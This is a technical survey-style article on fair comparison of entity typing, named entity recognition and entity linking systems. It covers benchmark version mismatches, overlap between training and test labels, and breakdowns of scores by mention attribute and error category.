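Reasoning helped both model families most on NCBI Disease, adding 0.26 for DeepSeek and 0.15 for Gemini, compared with at most 0.10 on the other two datasets. A dataset with complicated rules may therefore favour models that are good at applying instructions, regardless of their medical knowledge.

Written guidelines rarely contain all of a dataset's conventions. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), an earlier case study on NCBI Disease, argues that guidelines must be incomplete if new human annotators need training, and that what annotators learn in training should be added to the guidelines. Kim and colleagues automated this step with a language model, which labelled ten documents, compared its answers with the annotators', and wrote a new rule to correct its most frequent kind of error.

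In one case, GPT-5 had missed conditions that appeared in lists, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". The new rule was to mark each item as a class of disease. Missed mentions of that class fell from seven to one in the ten documents, though the revision also introduced some false positives. On the 100 test documents, the revised guidelines typically added only 0.01 to 0.03 to F1, and GPT-5 reached 0.76 on NCBI Disease. The remaining errors could come from unwritten conventions or from the model's failure to apply the written ones, and F1 does not distinguish between them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may follow long guidelines more reliably.

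## Training data and test-set versions

A system's training data may resemble one benchmark more than another, and two papers may use different test sets that share a name. Both problems can make a comparison between models unfair, and they are easier to miss than giving only one model the annotation guidelines.

### Encoders trained on Wikipedia

Abhishek and colleagues trained their joint model on FIGER's Wikipedia sentences, the largest of their three training sets. They then reused its encoders (the networks that read the mention and the sentence) on OntoNotes and BBN. In one experiment, the joint model started from the Wikipedia encoders and then trained as usual. In another, AFET used the encoders' output in place of its hand-designed features. These are the micro-F1 scores:

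| System | OntoNotes | BBN |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model, trained from scratch | 0.633 | 0.757 |
| Joint model, started from Wikipedia encoders | 0.637 | 0.795 |
| AFET with hand-designed features | 0.646 | 0.747 |
| AFET with features from Wikipedia encoders | 0.635 | 0.792 |

The Wikipedia encoders raised the joint model's score by 3.8 points on BBN but only 0.4 on OntoNotes. They raised AFET's score by 4.5 points on BBN and lowered it by 1.1 on OntoNotes, where AFET's strict accuracy also fell from 0.553 to 0.471.

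Abhishek and colleagues conclude that this kind of transfer helps when the datasets are similar, and that OntoNotes contains different kinds of mentions from the other two. Genre can't explain the result, since OntoNotes and BBN both consist of news, but training-set size might. BBN has 86,078 training mentions and OntoNotes 220,398, and a system with less data of its own usually gains more from transferred encoders. Repeating the experiment with OntoNotes cut down to BBN's size would separate the two explanations.

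The reversal between these systems also depends on the encoders. With its original features, AFET beats the joint model on OntoNotes but loses to it on BBN. When both systems use Wikipedia encoders, the joint model leads on both datasets, but only by 0.002 and 0.003.

### Training labels that differ from test labels

BBN's training and test texts come from the same newspaper, but their labels have different origins. Ali, Sun and colleagues (2020) report in *Fine-Grained Named Entity Typing over Distantly Supervised Data Based on Refined Representations* that the program DBpedia Spotlight labelled the training mentions in the version of BBN used for entity typing. This is consistent with counts by Abhishek and colleagues, who found that about 24% of the training mentions, but none of the test mentions, have labels on more than one path through the type hierarchy.

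Onoe, Boratko and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Fine-Grained Entity Types with Box Embeddings*, found systematic shifts of this kind in both BBN and FIGER. They developed the region-based system Box4Types and compared it with a version that represents types as vectors. For BBN and FIGER, they scored both versions on development sets drawn from the same distribution as the training data, as well as on the usual test sets. These are the loose macro-F1 scores:

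| Dataset | Development set: regions / vectors | Test set: regions / vectors |
|---|---|---|
| BBN | 92.4 / 92.3 | 78.7 / 78.3 |
| FIGER | 94.3 / 94.7 | 79.4 / 81.6 |
| OntoNotes | Not reported | 77.3 / 76.2 |

Both versions score 13 to 15 points lower on the test sets than on the development sets. They learned the training labels well, but the test sets are labeled differently. In BBN's training data, for example, many mentions are labeled both "person" and "organization", and buildings appear under both "facility" and "fac", while the test set uses only "fac".

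The region version scores higher than the other version on OntoNotes but lower on FIGER. Onoe and colleagues suggest that their settings, tuned only on OntoNotes, were a poor fit for FIGER. They also found inconsistent labels in FIGER's test set, where some mentions have the type "/organization/sports_team" but not its parent, "/organization". A system that predicts both types for such a mention gets a precision of 0.5 and fails strict accuracy, while a system that predicts only the sports-team type gets full marks.

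This flaw may have hurt the region version more. On the Ultra-Fine development set, the region version predicted the parent along with the subtype 92.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the vector version. But FIGER has only 563 test mentions, so a 2.2-point gap is about 12 mentions.

A mismatch between training and test data can also hide the value of a component. Zhang and colleagues used a development set to choose a separate prediction cut-off for each type. This raised micro-F1 over a single cut-off by 1.9 points on BBN, 0.8 on OntoNotes and 0.1 on FIGER. They attribute the small gain on FIGER to its training and test data coming from different sources.

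### Measuring the overlap in labels

In zero-shot entity recognition, a system must find types for which it has seen no training examples. Developers now train such systems on huge automatically labelled datasets with thousands of types, and these often include the benchmark's own types. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *FAMILIARITY*, found that some training sets contained more than 80% of the types in the benchmarks. Their measure, Familiarity, estimates how closely the training labels match the benchmark labels. For each benchmark type, the calculation goes as follows:

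1. Use a language model to turn the names of the benchmark type and every training type into vectors. Compute the cosine similarity between the benchmark type and each training type, and replace negative values with 0.
2. Repeat each similarity once for every training mention of that type, so that frequent types count more.
3. Sort the resulting list from highest to lowest and keep the first *K* values, s₁ to s_K. Golde and colleagues use *K* = 1,000.
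4. Take a weighted average in which the value at position *k* has weight 1/*k*:

- Familiarity = Σₖ (sₖ / k) / Σₖ (1 / k)

The score for the whole benchmark is the mean over its types. It ranges from 0 to 1.

As a small example, suppose *K* is 4 and the benchmark type is "person". The training data has two mentions of "human", with a similarity of 0.8, and ten of "location", with a similarity of 0.3. The four highest similarities are therefore 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, and familiarity is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.075) / (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.66. Two more mentions of "human" would raise familiarity to 0.80, and further ones would not change it. With *K* = 1,000, the 100 most similar mentions account for 69% of the total weight.

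Golde and colleagues trained the same architecture, GLiNER, on five datasets and tested it on seven benchmarks. Training on the two datasets with the lowest Familiarity (0.563 and 0.695) gave average F1 scores of 28.7 and 38.0. Training on the other three, with Familiarity between 0.887 and 0.899, gave averages from 55.1 to 58.5. However, the datasets also differ in quality. For example, the two with the lowest Familiarity have labels derived automatically from knowledge bases, while GPT-3.5 annotated NuNER and PileNER, two of the other three.

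A second experiment controls for this better. Golde and colleagues took NuNER and PileNER and kept only some of the types in each, according to how similar they were to the closest benchmark type. They then trained a new model on each reduced dataset:

| Similarity of the types kept | NuNER: Familiarity / F1 | PileNER: Familiarity / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.865 / 42.5 | 0.896 / 43.5 |
| Medium | 0.637 / 30.9 | 0.551 / 26.2 |
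| Low | 0.364 / 23.7 | 0.389 / 29.8 |

On NuNER, F1 rises from 23.7 to 42.5 with no change to the architecture. A new zero-shot system with its own training set could therefore beat an older one by a wide margin merely because its labels are closer to the benchmark's. The relationship is not strict, since on PileNER F1 rises by 3.6 points from the medium to the low group although Familiarity falls.

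For the five full datasets, Familiarity's correlation with F1 across benchmark types ranges from 0.30 to 0.52, so it accounts for only about 9% to 27% of the variance. Golde and colleagues point out that the measure compares only the names of types. Familiarity would be high for two datasets that both have a type called "organization", even if they annotate it by different rules. It also doesn't account for what the underlying language model learned about entities before this training.

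### Four cybersecurity datasets

Jalocha, Schmidt and Michelsen (2025), in *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER*, tested what happens when the names of the types do match. They mapped the labels of four datasets of security reports and articles to the same four types: organization, system, vulnerability and malware. Then they trained a model based on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on each dataset and scored it on the development sets of all four. These are the F1 scores for exact mentions:

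| Training data | CyNER | APTNER | AttackER | DNRTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyNER | **0.73** | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| APTNER | 0.55 | **0.59** | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| AttackER | 0.37 | 0.26 | **0.61** | 0.34 |
| DNRTI | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 | **0.63** |

The models average 0.64 on the datasets they were trained on and 0.31 on the others. As with the coreference models trained on OntoNotes and PreCo, the order of two models can depend on the test data. The DNRTI-trained model beats the CyNER-trained one on AttackER (0.30 to 0.24) but loses to it on APTNER (0.21 to 0.32). The architecture is the same in every row, so if a paper compared two architectures trained on different datasets, readers could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the architectures.

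Much of the loss comes from conflicting definitions. CyNER classes the code names of hacker groups as malware, while the mapping makes them organizations in AttackER. AttackER also marks general phrases such as "the malware", which CyNER mostly leaves unmarked. If we ignore types and check only the boundaries of mentions, the CyNER-trained model's score on DNRTI rises from 0.25 to 0.57. Two of the datasets contain the sentence "APT32 actors continue to deliver the malicious attachments via spear-phishing emails." Both mark the group, but only one also marks the attachments and the spear-phishing.

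Jalocha and colleagues hoped that shared labels would let them combine the datasets into a larger and better training set. Instead, the combined model did worse than the single-dataset models on all four development sets:

| Development set | Trained on that dataset | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| DNRTI | **0.63** | 0.52 |
| AttackER | **0.61** | 0.51 |
| APTNER | **0.59** | 0.49 |
| CyNER | **0.73** | 0.67 |

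Jalocha and colleagues attribute the combined model's lower performance mainly to conflicting annotations, but its coarser training labels may account for some of the difference. The combined model learned four merged types directly. The single-dataset models learned the original, more detailed labels, and the researchers merged their predictions into the same four types afterwards.

Another model shared layers across all the datasets but had a separate output layer for each dataset's original labels. It scored between 0.01 lower and 0.03 higher than models trained on one dataset. Keeping the label sets separate seems to have avoided the damage, but the additional data brought no consistent gain.

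### One test set, several training sets

Systems evaluated on the same test set may have been trained on different data. *Neural Architectures for Fine-grained Entity Type Classification* (Shimaoka, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2016) lists the training sets behind published typing results. Ling and Weld used two million Wikipedia sentences. Two groups, including Gillick and colleagues, used separate collections of Google News articles that outsiders can't obtain. A fourth group removed suspect labels from the Wikipedia data, and Shimaoka and colleagues' earlier system used 2.6 million Wikipedia examples.

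The difference in training data changes how large the improvement looks. The new system, trained on two million examples, reached a micro-F1 of 75.36 on FIGER, only 0.42 points above the earlier system's published score of 74.94. When the new system's developers retrained the earlier system on the same two million examples, its score dropped to 71.58, and the lead grew to 3.78 points.

Shimaoka and colleagues built a system with features like those of Gillick and colleagues and trained it on public data. It scored 60.16 on OntoNotes, 9.85 points below Gillick and colleagues' 70.01. Shimaoka and colleagues treat this gap as evidence of how much the training data matters, though they decline to say why it is so large.

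Gillick and colleagues raised their system's score from 62.00 to 70.01 by using rules to prune doubtful labels. Shimaoka and colleagues trained on unpruned labels, so their score of 60.16 is more fairly compared with 62.00. Most of the gap between 60.16 and 70.01 therefore probably comes from cleaner labels rather than from the amount or source of the news text, although the two systems also differ in some features and in how they combine predictions. Other researchers could prune the public data in the same way, even without access to Google's articles.

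However, researchers cannot always reproduce published gains from cleaning labels. Shimaoka and colleagues list two systems that use a cleaning method called PLE, with micro-F1 scores of 74.9 and 68.1 on FIGER, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues could reproduce its benefits. Zhang and colleagues ran the public code and reported 64.54 for PLE. A new system that scored 70 would therefore fall below the higher PLE score in the first paper but beat PLE in the second.

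### The versions of OntoNotes

Gillick and colleagues annotated 12,017 mentions in 77 OntoNotes documents. They left pronouns out of their evaluation, which reduced the total to 11,197, and divided the documents into 16 for development and 61 for testing. Later papers used two test sets:

| Paper | Test mentions | Pronouns included? |
|---|---|---|
| Shimaoka and colleagues | 8,963 | No |
| Abhishek and colleagues | 9,603, minus a random tenth used for tuning | Yes |
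| Zhang and colleagues | 8,963 | No |
| Ali and colleagues | 9,603 | Yes |
| Onoe and colleagues | About 9,000, from Shimaoka and colleagues' split | No |
| *Few-Shot Fine-Grained Entity Typing with Automatic Label Interpretation and Instance Generation* | 8,963 before the removal of rare types | No |

The two versions appear to be nearly identical apart from the pronouns. About 651 of the 9,603 mentions (6.78%) are pronouns, and removing them leaves 8,952, which is 11 fewer than the 8,963 test mentions in Zhang and colleagues' version. Adding the 2,202 development mentions in that version gives 11,165, which is close to the 11,197 that Gillick and colleagues counted without pronouns.

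At least one published table mixes the versions. Zhang and colleagues' OntoNotes table includes these micro-F1 scores:

| System | Micro-F1 | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' system | 67.61 | Without pronouns |
| Shimaoka and colleagues' system | 64.91 | Without pronouns |
| AFET | 64.70 | With pronouns |
| Abhishek and colleagues' joint model | 63.30 | With pronouns |

The last column is not in the original table. Zhang and colleagues warn that two other systems had different training data, but not that the test sets differed. Since Abhishek and colleagues gained around 3% by removing pronouns, their joint model would probably score between 65.2 and 66.3 on the other version, which would put it above rather than below Shimaoka and colleagues' system. Zhang and colleagues' system would still be first, but its lead over the joint model would shrink from 4.3 points to between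 1.3 and 2.4.

Attentive, Shimaoka and colleagues' earlier design, allows a rough check on this estimate. It scored 58.6 in Abhishek and colleagues' tests with pronouns and 61.65 in Shimaoka and colleagues' tests without them. The training sets differed slightly in size, but the 3.05-point gap is about what we would expect from the pronouns.

Ali and colleagues' table is more consistent. They copied most of its scores from earlier papers, saying that those papers used the same data settings, and the scores for AFET, Attentive and the joint model do come from the version with pronouns. But their own OntoNotes score of 68.5 is not directly comparable with the 70.9 that Onoe and colleagues later reported on the version without pronouns. The 2.4-point gap is smaller than the likely effect of the pronouns.

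### The versions of BBN and FIGER

BBN also has at least two test sets. Ali and colleagues, like Abhishek and colleagues, used the smaller one, with 13,187 mentions, while Zhang and colleagues used the one with 13,766. The training data may well be the same, because Zhang and colleagues' 84,078 training mentions and 2,000 development mentions add up to the 86,078 that Abhishek and colleagues report. Abhishek and colleagues deleted mentions without labels, which might explain some of the 579-mention difference between the test sets. Zhang and colleagues' table again combines scores from both versions. Their lead over the joint model in micro-F1 is only 1.2 points, and the additional mentions make up 4% of their test set, so the mismatch could account for a good part of that lead.

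The papers use the same FIGER test set of about 563 mentions, but in different ways. Abhishek and colleagues set aside a tenth of it for tuning, which left about 507 mentions for the final score. Zhang and colleagues tuned their system on 10,000 separate mentions instead. Onoe and colleagues used the same 10,000 mentions, but only to choose the best of five training runs. Their scores of over 94 on those mentions show how little the mentions resemble the test set. A researcher who tunes on real test mentions can adapt the system to the human labels, which may be an advantage, although 56 mentions are too few for reliable tuning. Abhishek and colleagues found much more variation between runs on FIGER than on the other datasets and suggested that the tiny tuning set was the reason.

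### Changes to labels, predictions and baselines

Researchers who study learning from a few examples often remove rare types, because they need several examples of each type for training and testing. *Few-Shot Fine-Grained Entity Typing* reports a micro-F1 of 77.2 on OntoNotes after training on five examples per type. Onoe and colleagues' system scored 70.9 after training on the full set of 250,000 examples. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the few-shot test used only 21 of the 89 types. An ordinary fully trained model scored 75.2 on that reduced set.

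Some versions of a dataset differ in the number of labels per mention. Ali and colleagues excluded a 2018 system by Xu and Barbosa from their comparison because its developers had converted the training and test data to one label per mention. A score on such data does not measure whether a system can recognise that Monopoly is both a game and a product.

Correcting a system's predictions can also affect comparisons. Onoe and colleagues applied three rules to their systems' output on BBN. They deleted "person" if the system had also predicted "organization", deleted "location" if it had predicted "gpe" (a country, city or similar place), and changed "facility" to "fac". They clearly marked the corrected scores and explained that a competing system already used knowledge of the type hierarchy. But they did not report the uncorrected scores, so readers can't tell how much the rules helped or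 whether other systems would have gained as much.

A paper may also copy a competitor's scores from the wrong variant of a system. Onoe and colleagues describe Zhang and colleagues' system as using information from the whole document, but the OntoNotes and BBN scores they list for it match the variant without that information. On BBN, they give its loose macro-F1 as 75.7, while the full system scored 77.75. The region version's lead there is therefore about 1 point rather than 3.

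### What a paper needs to report

Readers can judge whether two scores are comparable only if the paper gives the following details:

- **Test data:** the source of the file, the number of mentions and types, and whether it includes pronouns. The name "OntoNotes" is not enough.
- **Tuning data:** where the development set came from, and whether any of it was part of the published test set.
- **Training data:** the number of examples, who or what labelled them, any cleaning, and any additional datasets. For zero-shot systems, this includes the overlap with the benchmark's types.
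- **Changes:** any types removed, labels converted or predictions corrected, with scores before and after the change where possible.
- **Competitors' scores:** whether the researchers copied each score or ran the system themselves, and which data and variant of the system it refers to.

Publishing the predictions for each mention would help even more. With the joint model's predictions for all 9,603 OntoNotes mentions, anyone could remove the 651 pronouns and calculate a score nearly comparable with scores on the other version.

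## Breaking scores down by class and mention type

If a model's predictions are public, anyone can also score them on one kind of mention at a time. This shows which kinds of mention each model handles better, and counting those mentions in each dataset shows how much they affect the overall score. The 2017 table of OntoNotes types was a breakdown by class, and the coreference scores for generic and nested mentions were breakdowns by kind of mention. Other researchers have automated the method for entity recognition and entity linking.

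### How a breakdown works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an attribute of the mentions, such as their class, kind or length.
2. Divide its values into groups and assign every test mention to one of them.
3. Score each model separately on each group.
4. Compare the models within each group, and compare the sizes of the groups across datasets.

If each model leads in the same groups on every dataset, the mix of mentions may fully explain a ranking reversal. But if one model beats the other on names in one dataset and loses to it on names in another, the datasets must differ in some other way.

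Recall within a group is easy to calculate, because every true mention has a known class, kind and length. Precision is harder when the system also has to find the mentions, because a false positive may not match any true mention and so have no true class or kind. Evaluators usually group these false positives by the properties of the prediction.

This can put one mistake in two groups. Suppose that a text contains ten one-word names and ten two-word names. A system finds all the one-word names but shortens five of the others, for example by marking only "York" in "New York". In a breakdown by length, the five missed names are false negatives in the two-word group, and the five shortened ones are false positives in the one-word group:

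| Group | Correct | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two words | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The system recognises every one-word name but loses a third of its precision on them, while its precision on two-word names is perfect. Recall is clearer here because it shows that all the errors involve the longer names.

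In entity typing, the mentions are usually given, so every wrong label belongs to a known mention and can be counted under names, nominals or pronouns. In a breakdown by class, a wrong label counts against the class the system predicted, so AFET's surplus "/other" labels counted against "/other".

### Eight attributes for entity recognition

Fu, Liu and Neubig (2020), in *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition*, automated this procedure and applied it to twelve models and six datasets. The datasets were CoNLL2003, a collection of Twitter messages called WNUT-2016, and four parts of OntoNotes 5.0: broadcast news, broadcast conversation, magazines and weblogs. They used eight attributes:

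| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Entity length | Words in the mention |
| Sentence length | Words in the sentence |
| Entity density | Mentions in the sentence, divided by its length |
| Unknown-word density | Words in the sentence that never occur in the training data, divided by its length |
| Entity frequency | How often the mention occurs in the training data |
| Token frequency | How often a single word occurs in the training data |
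| Entity label consistency | How often the mention has the same label in the training data |
| Token label consistency | The same for a single word |

For a mention *x* with label *y*, label consistency is:

- Consistency = (training occurrences of *x* with label *y*) / (all training occurrences of *x*)

Suppose "New York" occurs ten times in the training data, seven times as a location and three times as an organisation. If it is a location in the test sentence, its consistency is 0.7. If a model wrongly predicts "organisation", Fu and colleagues calculate the false positive's consistency from the predicted label, which gives 0.3. The missed location and the wrong organisation may therefore fall into different groups. A name that never occurs in training has no consistency under this formula, because both counts are zero.

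How values are grouped depends on the attribute. For entity length, the groups were one, two, three, and four or more words. For label consistency, many mentions had a value of exactly 0 or 1, so each of these values got its own group, and the remaining mentions were divided equally among the other groups.

Fu and colleagues then summarised each model's results on each attribute with two numbers. The first is Spearman's rank correlation between the order of the groups and their F1 scores, which is 1 if F1 rises from every group to the next and −1 if it always falls. The second is the standard deviation of the groups' F1 scores. The correlation is coarse when there are few groups. With four groups, swapping two neighbours in a perfect order reduces it from 1 to 0.8.

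A typical model combined GloVe, a set of ready-made word vectors, with an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. Its F1 nearly always fell as entities became longer or less consistently labeled. Averaged over the six datasets, the correlation with F1 was −0.92 for entity length and 0.90 for entity label consistency. For sentence length it was only −0.15, and the standard deviation of F1 across sentence-length groups was 4.0 points, compared with 12.0 across label-consistency groups.

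The standard deviation can mislead as a measure of quality. Fu and colleagues compared two kinds of output layer. A conditional random field (CRF) chooses the labels for a whole sentence together, while a simpler layer labels each word separately. The simpler layer had a smaller deviation across entity lengths (7.1 against 9.0), and they concluded that it copes better with long names. But a model that did equally badly on names of every length would have a deviation of zero, and the simpler layer had a lower average F1 (68.78 against 73.25). Their direct comparison also counts against that conclusion, since the CRF improved results on long names in the three datasets with the least consistent labels and brought no significant benefit on long names in the other three.

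### Why no recogniser won everywhere

None of the twelve models was best on all the datasets. The table gives F1 for four of them on five datasets. Flair, like BERT, is a language model whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding text. The convolutional network processes short windows of neighbouring words.

| Model | CoNLL2003 | Twitter | Conversation | Magazines | Weblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
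| Flair and GloVe | **93.03** | 45.96 | 77.23 | 85.56 | 63.38 |
| BERT | 91.11 | **47.77** | **81.03** | 86.90 | **66.35** |
| GloVe, convolutional network | 90.14 | 36.21 | 76.74 | **88.10** | 49.10 |
| GloVe, LSTM | 90.48 | 40.61 | 76.04 | 85.39 | 60.17 |

The last two models differ only in the network that reads the sentence. The convolutional one leads by 2.7 points on magazines, and the LSTM leads by 11.1 on weblogs. According to Fu and colleagues' breakdown, the convolutional network was better at long names on the datasets with consistent labels, while the LSTM was better at names with inconsistent labels. This could explain the reversal, since the LSTM has its largest leads on Twitter and weblogs, which have the least consistently labeled names of the six datasets. But the convolutional network doesn't always win where labels are consistent. The LSTM is slightly ahead on CoNLL2003,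 which also has highly consistent labels.

An average over the datasets would not show which network is better, and the published average is also misleading. Fu and colleagues list an average F1 of 75.52 for the convolutional model and 73.25 for the LSTM. The convolutional model's figure matches its mean over only five datasets, leaving out weblogs, one of the two on which it scored lowest. Its mean over all six is 71.12, which puts it behind the LSTM.

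Comparing Flair with ELMo, another language model with context-dependent vectors, shows that a breakdown by sentence length can be more consistent across datasets than a ranking by overall score. With GloVe added to both, Flair had the higher F1 on CoNLL2003, Twitter and weblogs, and ELMo had the higher F1 on the other three datasets. But Flair did worse than ELMo on long sentences in all six. Fu and colleagues attribute this to Flair processing text one character at a time, which may lose information over long distances. This finding would be more useful than the overall scores to a researcher choosing a recogniser for legal documents, which tend to have long sentences.

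### Error categories for entity linking

Entity linking systems can fail at finding a mention or at choosing the right entry in the knowledge base. Bast, Hertel and Prange (2022), in *ELEVANT*, presented a tool that separates the two automatically. It divides errors into three main categories with 15 subcategories in total:

- **Undetected mentions.** The subcategories cover mentions that begin with a lower-case letter, mentions of which the system linked only a part ("World Cup" in "2022 World Cup"), other partial overlaps, and the rest.
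- **False detections.** The system may have linked a lower-case word such as "love", which most benchmarks leave unmarked, or a mention whose true entity is missing from the knowledge base. It may also have found the right entity but marked the wrong words.
- **Wrong links.** These include nationality words such as "German", place names that stand for something else ("Berlin" for the German government), partial names such as a surname, and rare entities that the system confused with a more popular one. Two further subcategories record whether the right entity was among the candidates that the system considered.

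ELEVANT also gives precision, recall and F1 for 29 entity types. In one example, the linker TagMe has an overall precision of 29.5% and a recall of 47.0%. On organisations, its recall is the same but its precision is 57.7%. GENRE, a linker based on a language model, has an F1 of 70.1 overall and 70.7 on organisations, so its F1 lead over TagMe shrinks from 34 points overall to 19 on organisations. TagMe often links ordinary nouns, and a wrong link to "love" lowers its overall precision but not its precision on organisations.

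### What five linking benchmarks contain

In *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems*, the same team (Bast, Hertel and Prange, 2023) used the tool for a larger comparison of six linkers and a simple baseline on three established benchmarks and two new ones. The established benchmarks are AIDA-CoNLL, which adds links to the news articles of CoNLL2003; KORE50, a set of 50 sentences written to be difficult; and MSNBC, a set of 20 news articles from 2007. The new ones, News-Fair and Wiki-Fair, contain paragraphs from randomly selected news and Wikipedia articles.

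| Benchmark | Mentions | Lower-case | Missing from knowledge base | Nationality words | Place names for something else | Partial names | Rare entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA-CoNLL | 5,616 | 0% | 20% | 6% | 9% | 14% | 12% |
| KORE50 | 144 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 6% | 63% | 11% |
| MSNBC | 739 | 1% | 12% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 7% |
| News-Fair | 275 | 24% | 18% | 0% | 4% | 13% | 15% |
| Wiki-Fair | 1,035 | 18% | 12% | 4% | 0% | 14% | 13% |

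(The paper also gives the share of partial names in KORE50 as 59% and 61%.)

About 44% of the articles in AIDA-CoNLL are about sport, and in many of them "France" should link to a national team rather than the country. A system trained on similar articles can learn to prefer teams, which would cause errors in most other text. AIDA-CoNLL also has no lower-case mentions, so a linker that never links words such as "athlete" loses no points there, but it misses almost a quarter of the mentions in News-Fair.

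Bast and colleagues summarise each system by averaging its scores over the five benchmarks, with equal weight for each benchmark. Their error rates for wrong links count only mentions that the system had detected:

| System | F1 | F1 for finding mentions | Correct links among detected mentions | Errors: nationality words | Errors: place names for something else | Errors: partial names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
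| ReFinED | **73.3** | **82.7** | **89.2%** | 5.7% | 30.8% | **16.8%** |
| REL | 67.7 | 82.3 | 83.0% | 19.0% | **27.1%** | 25.0% |
| GENRE | 64.6 | 74.2 | 87.4% | **2.1%** | 28.4% | 18.8% |
| Ambiverse | 59.0 | 76.2 | 78.3% | 39.6% | 73.9% | 29.3% |
| Neural EL | 50.6 | 73.6 | 68.7% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 54.4% |
| Baseline | 46.3 | 74.0 | 63.8% | 53.1% | 100% | 65.5% |
| TagMe | 43.0 | 54.2 | 80.7% | 51.5% | 63.4% | 22.7% |

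REL beats GENRE overall because it finds more mentions, but GENRE is more accurate at linking the mentions it finds. If another program supplied the mentions, GENRE could well be the better choice.

Weighting the five benchmarks equally gives each of KORE50's 144 mentions as much influence as 39 of AIDA-CoNLL's 5,616. It also gives partial names 27% of the weight, though they make up about 17% of all mentions. Pooling all the mentions would not be neutral either, because AIDA-CoNLL would supply 72% of them and its sports teams would affect the result much more.

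### Linkers that change places

Bast and colleagues describe several systems whose rank depends on the benchmark, and the error categories explain some of the changes.

Ambiverse ranks best on KORE50 and near its worst on AIDA-CoNLL. Partial names dominate KORE50, and Ambiverse is relatively good at them. Its average error rate is 10.5 points higher than GENRE's on partial names, but 45.5 points higher on place names that stand for something else. These place names and nationality words are most common in AIDA-CoNLL. The research group that built Ambiverse created both datasets, so shared authorship can't fully explain why Ambiverse ranks higher on KORE50.

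The linker Efficient EL has an F1 of 85.0 on AIDA-CoNLL, second only to ReFinED, but it does very poorly on the other four benchmarks because the version that Bast and colleagues tested had been trained only on AIDA-CoNLL.

The ranking of two versions of REL also depends on the benchmark. The version that uses a 2014 copy of Wikipedia does better than the one that uses a 2019 copy on every benchmark except Wiki-Fair, which comes from a 2020 copy. Many of the older version's wrong links on Wiki-Fair fit none of the special subcategories. Bast and colleagues take this as a sign that the right entities were missing from its knowledge base, and the newer version's better result on Wiki-Fair supports this explanation.

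In AIDA-CoNLL, a fifth of the mentions have no entry in the original knowledge base, though some of these entities have since gained one. ReFinED produces the most links for these mentions, and on inspection many are correct. The benchmark counts even the correct links as errors, so a high error count for these mentions partly reflects better coverage.

TagMe's results on KORE50 show why two systems need to be compared on the same mentions. TagMe ranked second in the share of detected mentions it linked correctly, but it found the smallest share of mentions. It missed or mislinked 24 of the 28 partial names that Ambiverse linked wrongly. Its high accuracy therefore came partly from skipping difficult names. Counting missed mentions as errors, or scoring only the mentions that both systems detected, would remove this advantage.

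### Benchmarks that accept more than one answer

Some apparent errors are disagreements about the correct link. In "American athlete Whittington", "American" could link to the United States, its citizens or a language, because Wikidata (the knowledge base in this study) has no entry for the property of being American. Most benchmarks accept only one of these, so a system that chooses another gets both a false positive and a false negative.

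In the full example sentence, Whittington missed the "2013–14 season" because of a "torn ACL", a knee injury. Suppose a system links "American" to the citizens and links "athlete", "Whittington", the season and the injury correctly. If a benchmark marks all five mentions but accepts only the country for "American", the system has four correct links, one false positive and one false negative, for an F1 of 0.80. If the benchmark also accepts the citizens, F1 is 1.00. If it marks only "American" and "Whittington" and accepts only the country for "American", the system has one correct link, four false positives and one false negative, for an F1 of 0.29.

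Bast and colleagues designed News-Fair and Wiki-Fair to reduce this problem. They published a list of entity types to annotate, including occupations and diseases as well as people and places. Some mentions have alternative answers. For "Chatham, New Jersey", a system may link the whole phrase to the town, or link the town and the state separately. The two separate links count as one correct answer, but only if both are right.

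Other mentions, including dates and quantities, are optional, so linking them correctly or leaving them out does not change a system's score. Wiki-Fair has 1,761 annotations, of which 455 are optional and 120 have alternatives. News-Fair has 507, of which 89 are optional and 23 have alternatives.

The linkers' scores were closer together on these two benchmarks than on the older ones. More tolerant scoring may be one reason, but the texts and the kinds of entity also differ. We could isolate the effect of the scoring by rescoring the same Wiki-Fair predictions with only one answer allowed for each mention.

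### Breakdowns in 2025 and 2026

Newer linkers use large language models, but some evaluations still rely on a single score. *Knowledge Graph Entity Linking via Interactive Reasoning and Exploration with GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) describes a system in which a language model searches Wikidata step by step before choosing a link. The system won a competition to link 84,907 table cells, with an F1 of 75.8. An earlier entry with a smaller model and fewer search functions had scored 72.8.

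The system marked 20.1% of cells as having no matching entity in its first entry and 12.6% in its second. The improvement may therefore have come largely from cells that the first version left unmatched, or the second version may have matched cells more accurately throughout. Separate scores for these cells would show which, but the competition reported only the total score.

For ordinary text, the same research group still uses ELEVANT. The University of Freiburg's *GRASP entity linking results* cover six language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.7, on the five benchmarks from 2023, with updated versions of the two fair ones. They also include ReFinED and GENRE for comparison. The release contains the links, so other researchers can group them by attributes they choose.

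It also includes two Claude models, but these ran only on KORE50, MSNBC and 20 articles from Wiki-Fair. An average over those three benchmarks would leave out AIDA-CoNLL and its sports teams, so it is not comparable to an average over all five.

### Overlapping attributes

A gap between two models in one group may come from a different attribute that happens to be common in that group. In an invented example, length has no effect on either of two models. Both recognise 90% of the names that they saw in training. On unseen names, model A recognises 70% and model B 50%. Suppose that 80% of long names and 20% of short names are unseen:

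| Names | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Long | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Short and seen, or long and seen | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Short and unseen, or long and unseen | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

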